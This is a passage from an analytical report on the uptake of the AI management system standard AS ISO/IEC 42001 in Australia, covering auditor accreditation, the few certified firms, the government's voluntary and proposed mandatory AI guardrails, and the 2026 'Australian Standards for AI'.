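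All six organisations sell advice or technology services, and several advise clients on AI risk. None is a bank, hospital, retailer or recruiter. However, companies that depend on clients' trust have good reason to publicise a certificate, and others may have obtained one without announcing it.

### JASANZ, its four certification bodies and the new rules for auditors

JASANZ accredits certification bodies. Australia and New Zealand created it by treaty in 1991, and it takes part in international arrangements under which accreditors recognise one another's accredited certificates. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand*, these certificates are trusted in more than 100 economies.

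JASANZ's *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation* names Intertek SAI Global as the first body it accredited under its AI Management System Scheme. The parent company, Intertek (2025), announced the accreditation, which covers certification worldwide, on 30 July 2025. No certification body therefore had JASANZ accreditation to audit against the standard for more than 17 months after Standards Australia published it. Another ten months passed before Nexon announced that it was the first organisation Intertek SAI Global had certified. As the only JASANZ-accredited body at the outset, Intertek SAI Global would hardly have waited so long for its first client if demand had been close to the level in the 2024 index.

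In September 2026 the Australian-owned A Good Certification Group also gained accreditation. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that JASANZ has accredited four bodies, wherever they are based. techpartner.news called the company one of four accredited bodies "globally", which could suggest that only four organisations in the world may audit against ISO/IEC 42001, but other countries' accreditors have approved more. BSI certified Sekuro with accreditation from RvA, UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, and did not list JASANZ. An Australian company therefore has more than four accredited auditors to choose from.

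A company can also choose an unaccredited auditor. BSI (2025) warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers as firms hurried to sell AI audits. BSI has an interest in saying so, but the risk is real, since a weak auditor can issue an impressive-looking certificate.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, deals with this problem. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It adds requirements specific to AI, which, according to Standards New Zealand's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), help certification bodies demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. Accreditors can assess certification bodies against it, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists it among the programme's documents.

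One rule bars a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, according to the clause quoted in *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditor, NABCB. Without it, a firm could design a client's management system and then certify its own work. BSI audited KPMG nine months before these requirements came out. MinterEllison's announcement cites only the general rules, though its auditor may have followed both sets.

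### No official count

The ISO Survey counts certificates by standard each year, but the 2024 edition, as reproduced in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), has no row for ISO/IEC 42001. It lists 16 standards, from ISO 9001 with almost 1.5 million certificates to one with 26. The survey counts only certificates from bodies with recognised accreditation, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021), so even if it had covered ISO/IEC 42001, it would have left out a certificate like KPMG's original one.

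JASANZ's announcement of its scheme gives no number either. The department says JASANZ-accredited bodies have issued more than 200,000 certificates across all fields, but gives no separate figure for AI. Even a complete JASANZ count would leave out companies like Sekuro, whose auditor relied on foreign accreditation. BSI wrote in April 2026 that "only a small number" of organisations had achieved certification, and it was not referring to Australia alone.

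In March and April 2024, about 266 respondents in a single survey sample intended to implement the standard, but two and a half years later there are only six named certificate holders. Lack of time does not explain the gap, since KPMG needed only about eight months. A company can follow every clause without paying an auditor, and Standards Australia told its webinar audience that the standard might well be enough as an internal framework. Counting certificates misses all such companies, while the surveys include many that had only a plan or a vague impression. The number of Australian organisations that run an AI management system to this standard is probably well above six, but the one-third share in the 2025 index is too high to believe.

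### Clients, insurers and the network

Neither the surveys nor the certificates establish why a company chose the standard. The published results of both indexes include no question about where respondents had heard of it or what persuaded them. There is also no earlier awareness figure to compare with the 68 per cent, so we cannot tell whether the network's first year made any difference. Respondents could also have learned of the standard from news coverage of its publication or a consultant's sales call.

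The companies talk mostly about customers. Clayton Utz said that clients and insurers increasingly ask how it manages AI risks, and Newcomb called the certificate "part of our answer". MinterEllison addressed its announcement to government, regulated and corporate clients. Revio's founder, John Baird, said the firm did not want to ask clients to do something it had not done itself. Nexon supplies state and local governments, so tenders may have played a part, but it does not mention them in its announcement. The companies do not mention foreign law either, although Standards Australia said in March 2024 that it was the reason some organisations were preparing.

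None of the six companies' announcements mentions the Responsible AI Network or Standards Australia. This is only weak evidence that they had no influence, because companies write press releases to impress customers and seldom thank workshop organisers. Clayton Utz based the objectives of its management system on the government's AI ethics principles, but these date from 2019, well before the network. KPMG had its team in place by the end of February 2024. The network's workshop on the management system standard most likely took place on 29 February, almost certainly too late to have prompted KPMG's decision, though an earlier workshop could have done so.

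## Policy papers and submissions: the standard in Australia's debate on AI assurance

In September 2024 the Australian Government published two documents that could have given companies a stronger reason to adopt AS ISO/IEC 42001 than workshops could. One was voluntary guidance that drew heavily on the standard. The other proposed compulsory checks on high-risk AI, in which companies might have been able to use certification to the standard as evidence. The government later simplified the guidance and did not go ahead with the checks.

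### How the Voluntary AI Safety Standard used AS ISO/IEC 42001

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) sets out ten guardrails, each with a list of numbered actions. It is written mainly for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems or supply them as part of a product or service. The department named AS ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as its most important sources. Of the 83 endnotes attached to the guardrails, 66 cite AS ISO/IEC 42001.

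Guardrail 2, on risk management, follows the standard closely. An organisation decides how much AI risk it will tolerate, assesses each system, puts controls in place and repeats the assessment at intervals or after a significant change. The endnotes cite clauses 6.1, 8.2 and 8.3 for these steps. The guardrail is looser on impact assessments. It calls for one only where people may be exposed to harm, whereas AS ISO/IEC 42001 always requires one. It also includes steps with no endnote, such as deciding whether to make developers build in watermarks or similar safeguards.

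The differences are larger in guardrail 4, on testing. An organisation must write measurable acceptance criteria, link each one to a possible harm and state the threshold at which it considers the harm under control. It must then test the system on data the developer did not use for training. General-purpose systems also need adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave. The endnotes cite AS ISO/IEC 42001 for the criteria but cite nothing for the test plan. They also cite clause 9.2 for audits of individual AI systems, although that clause covers internal audits of the management system.

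The guidance illustrates such criteria with an invented manufacturer, ManufaxCo. Its system for spotting warehouse hazards must detect more than 90 per cent of them, and fewer than 30 per cent of the work stoppages it triggers may be unnecessary. A pilot produces too many false alarms because the lighting and camera angles differ from those in the training data, so the company retrains the system and tests it again. ManufaxCo chose these figures itself, so the Voluntary AI Safety Standard has no pass mark either, but an assessor could at least compare the results with written figures.

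The endnotes for guardrail 7, which lets people challenge an AI system's use or outcomes, cite clause 7.4 on communication and a control under which outsiders can report harm. Reporting harm is different from contesting a decision. The guardrail also calls for a process for remedying problems and a named person to oversee complaints, but there is no endnote for the named person. A rejected job applicant would therefore get more from guardrail 7 than from the control it cites.

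The department could have cited a published standard without help from the network or Standards Australia, so the acknowledgements are better evidence of their involvement than these citations. The National AI Centre credited three network partners (Data61, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute) with helping to create the guidance, and thanked others for input to the consultation. It listed Standards Australia separately, among organisations that reviewed the draft, which was apparently a smaller contribution than those of the three partners. The acknowledgements do not record what the review changed.

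### Guardrail 10

The second document, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. It also proposed applying them to all general-purpose AI models. One of its examples of a high-risk system was a service that scans CVs and determines whether someone is suitable for a job. The invented recruiter's tool only scores applicants, but it would have been at least a borderline case.

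The first nine mandatory guardrails closely matched the voluntary ones, but the tenth would have required conformity assessment instead of consultation with the people affected. An organisation would have had to show that it met the other guardrails before putting a high-risk system on the market. It would have had to repeat the assessment periodically, and whenever it retrained the system or made a change that significantly affected compliance. The evidence would have come from the records kept under guardrail 9 and the accountability process under guardrail 1.

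The department left open who would do the assessments. It named developers, third parties, and government entities or regulators as options, and said the choice might differ between the short and long term because there might not be enough qualified assessors. In each case, the organisation would have received a "certification of compliance" to show the public. This wording blurs the difference between a developer's own assessment and an independent audit, which the public would have needed to tell apart.

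Standards had a supporting role in the proposal, which could grow. The department noted that a law can set out principles and treat following a standard as a way to show compliance, as the EU's AI Act does. Australia could consider the same approach, depending on the form of its legislation. A box in the paper described ISO/IEC 42001 as a baseline for more reliable and transparent AI, and the department also cited it for impact assessment and data governance. But for testing, the department referred readers to two technical reports, including the one on bias that Standards Australia had already added to its catalogue. The text on guardrail 10 named no standard, so a company could not assume that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would satisfy that guardrail.

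At least one network partner helped to shape the proposal. The Australian Information Industry Association said in a media release that it had been an active participant in the temporary expert group that advised the government (AIIA, 2024). The association held that seat in its own right, so its participation does not show that the network as a body had a say.

### What the submissions asked for

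The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) reported in *Taking responsibility* that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October.

AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) argued for recognising the standard across borders. The association wanted assessments under guardrail 10 to align with EU and Canadian rules, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, so that companies would not have to prove the same things several times. It preferred a narrow framework law that left the details to standards, which are easier to update. This would have given ISO/IEC 42001 a much larger role than the department had proposed.

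The association also opposed compulsory third-party audits. It argued that auditors of AI systems had no agreed professional standards and no governing body, so a requirement to hire them could delay the deployment of AI. This was a fair argument in October 2024, when JASANZ had not yet accredited anyone to audit against AS ISO/IEC 42001. The argument is weaker now for management systems, which have accredited auditors and a standard for the bodies that employ them, but those auditors do not necessarily know how to test a medical or hiring tool. The association's two requests also conflict somewhat. Foreign customers are more likely to accept evidence from an independent auditor than a company's own word, so they might not readily accept a scheme built mostly on self-assessment.

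The association's position on timing is less clear. In September it urged the government to adopt the guardrails quickly, before the next election if possible, but in its submission a month later it stressed the importance of "avoiding a rush into legislation".

The Australian Industry Group (Ai Group), another network partner, welcomed the government's proactive approach in its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024), but warned against undue burdens on companies, especially small and medium-sized ones. The same concern applies to certification, since a small firm with one high-risk tool may need much of the paperwork that a large firm can spread over fifty tools.

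The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, had different doubts. Its *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) generally supported the guardrails, and ASIC thought a framework law was more likely than sector-by-sector changes to give consistent minimum rules. But it asked whether regulators would be the most efficient choice to assess conformity, given the large and growing number of AI models in use. If regulators cannot do the work and industry does not want compulsory outside auditors, developers are left to assess themselves.

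ASIC also questioned whether an organisation can always judge the wider effects of its AI. Several financial firms might each consider a trading model low-risk, yet if they all use similar models or data, they may buy and sell at the same moment and destabilise the market. ASIC was writing about the definition of high risk, not about certificates, but the problem also applies to management systems. Ten firms could each carry out a careful assessment under AS ISO/IEC 42001 and miss a danger that arises only from their combined actions.

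ASIC was also concerned about the supply chain. A deployer often depends on the developer for information, and ASIC wanted rules for cases where one party's failure prevents another from complying. The hypothetical recruiter depends on its vendor in this way because it cannot inspect the vendor's training data.

### Would a certificate have counted towards guardrail 10?

The main objection to using AS ISO/IEC 42001 for high-risk AI is that a certificate covers an organisation's management, while a regulator needs to know whether a particular system is safe. Guardrail 10 was about systems. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, the catalogue entry for a European document on the subject, lists systems, data, design, claims, organisations and persons as separate objects of assessment.

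The audits would also have been too infrequent for guardrail 10, which would have required a new assessment whenever a significant change affected compliance. MinterEllison's certificate lasts about three years, with annual checks. A vendor that retrained its model a month after an audit would still have a valid certificate. Clause 8 requires a certified company to repeat its own assessments after such a change, but nobody outside the company has to review them until the next audit.

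Defenders of the certificate can reply that it supplies part of the evidence. Guardrail 10 would have relied on documents that a company with a working management system should already have, such as its risk assessments, lines of responsibility and inventory of AI systems. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard cites AS ISO/IEC 42001 for all three. A company with thirty high-risk systems could have used one governance audit for all of them, as long as the certificate's scope covered them.

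The facial recognition example in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' voluntary guidance helps to assess this reply. A vendor offers a fictional retailer, EcoRetail, a system that identifies known shoplifters with 99 per cent accuracy. With 300 visitors a day, about three people could be wrongly identified daily. EcoRetail consults its staff, who ask whether the system is equally accurate for everyone. The company learns that accuracy falls to 95 per cent for particular racial groups, which makes their error rate five times what the vendor's figure implies. EcoRetail decides not to buy because of the legal risk of collecting biometric data and the potential harm to customers, particularly those wrongly identified.

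An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check the kind of good process that made somebody ask the question. But only testing could show how often the system would misidentify people and which groups would suffer most. If EcoRetail had consulted its staff, recorded the figures and bought the system anyway, it might still have passed a management audit. The AIIA itself supports this objection, perhaps unintentionally. When it argued against the disclosure of training data, it told the department that testing a model's outputs gives the best indication of performance.

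The objection is right about what a certificate can prove, but that is no reason to ignore certificates. A sensible law could accept an accredited certificate as evidence of accountability and risk management, but it should still require separate tests of each high-risk system against stated limits.

### From mandatory guardrails back to guidance

The government did not put this arrangement into law. On 21 October 2025 it published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which reduces the ten voluntary guardrails to six practices. The online edition of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) describes the new guidance as an updated, simpler text that "evolves" the old one. The guidance is for developers as well as deployers, filling a gap the department acknowledged in 2024. Because it builds on the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which cited AS ISO/IEC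 42001, that standard has at least an indirect influence on it, but this is not evidence of new work by Standards Australia.

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails, including guardrail 10, in favour of voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to existing law. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described the position before July 2026 as technology-neutral laws and voluntary guidance instead of a comprehensive AI Act.

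This was a considerable change of direction. In the 2024 proposals paper, the department had reported an "overwhelming view" among respondents to an earlier consultation that voluntary compliance with the government's ethics principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. The change removed the most likely domestic legal reason to obtain an AS ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It may also help explain why the certified companies talk about clients and not regulators, although they never give this as the reason.

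In its response to the Senate inquiry on adopting AI, the Australian Government (2026) promised to keep promoting accountability, transparency and inclusion in international AI norms and standards, while supporting "interoperability for Australian industry". Standards Australia's committee IT-043 does this kind of work, and its 2020 roadmap had a similar aim. But the promise is about the government's own advocacy abroad and does not oblige any Australian company to follow a standard.

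Government purchasing could still create demand for certificates without a new law. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard advises buyers to write their expectations of suppliers into contracts, and the AIIA thought that, in the short term, responsibilities in the supply chain would be managed better through procurement and contracts than through regulation. The purchasing advice does not use AS ISO/IEC 42001, although that standard has its own controls on suppliers. Its endnotes all cite the World Economic Forum or British government guidelines.

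Federal agencies follow a separate Digital Transformation Agency policy on the responsible use of AI in government. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which runs the network, cites this policy in its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* and says it aligns its own use of AI with the government's Guidance for AI Adoption. Aligning with that guidance is different from holding a certificate, and a supplier needs a certificate only if a tender or contract requires it.

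### The "Australian Standards for AI" of July 2026

In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of "Australian Standards for AI" that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory" (quoted in University of Sydney 2026). The name is unfortunate because an Australian Standard is normally a voluntary document from Standards Australia, whereas these standards are to be legislation.

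They are also mostly about something else. Anthony Albanese's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) lists duties for large data centres, whose operators would have to:

- underwrite their own new power supply
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
- reduce their power use when the grid needs it
- use water as efficiently as possible

The government also promised strong protection for Australian artists and media whose work developers might use to train AI. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the standards will reflect expectations for data centres that the government announced in March. A company could comply fully with AS ISO/IEC 42001 without making these arrangements for power and water. The four duties on data centres also don't cover how well their customers manage hiring tools.

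A new Office of AI will design and legislate the standards with other government agencies, with the industry department as a close partner, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page. Neither this page nor the July announcement mentions Standards Australia or AS ISO/IEC 42001. In its July newsletter, Standards Australia (2026) reported that its head of research had recommended AS ISO/IEC 42001 at a conference on AI and energy in Melbourne, but neither that newsletter nor the August one mentioned the government's plan. Standards Australia therefore has no documented role in the government's standards so far, though it could gain one if the legislation refers to technical standards.

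In August, National Cabinet, which brings together the Prime Minister and the state and territory leaders, backed the framework. Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* reports that the federal government will work with the states and territories on consistent requirements for energy, water and land use, and that much of the detail is unsettled. In September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's consultation paper *Getting it right* (2026) asked for views on AI training and large data centres. The government expects to legislate early in 2027.

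Two details leave some room for AI assurance. The consultation also covers the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). The July announcement also promised a simpler process for verifying compliance with "energy, water, safety and other requirements", but didn't name who would verify it. Guardrail 10 left the same question open in 2024. It should be easier to answer for water and electricity, which an inspector can meter, than for the safety of a model.
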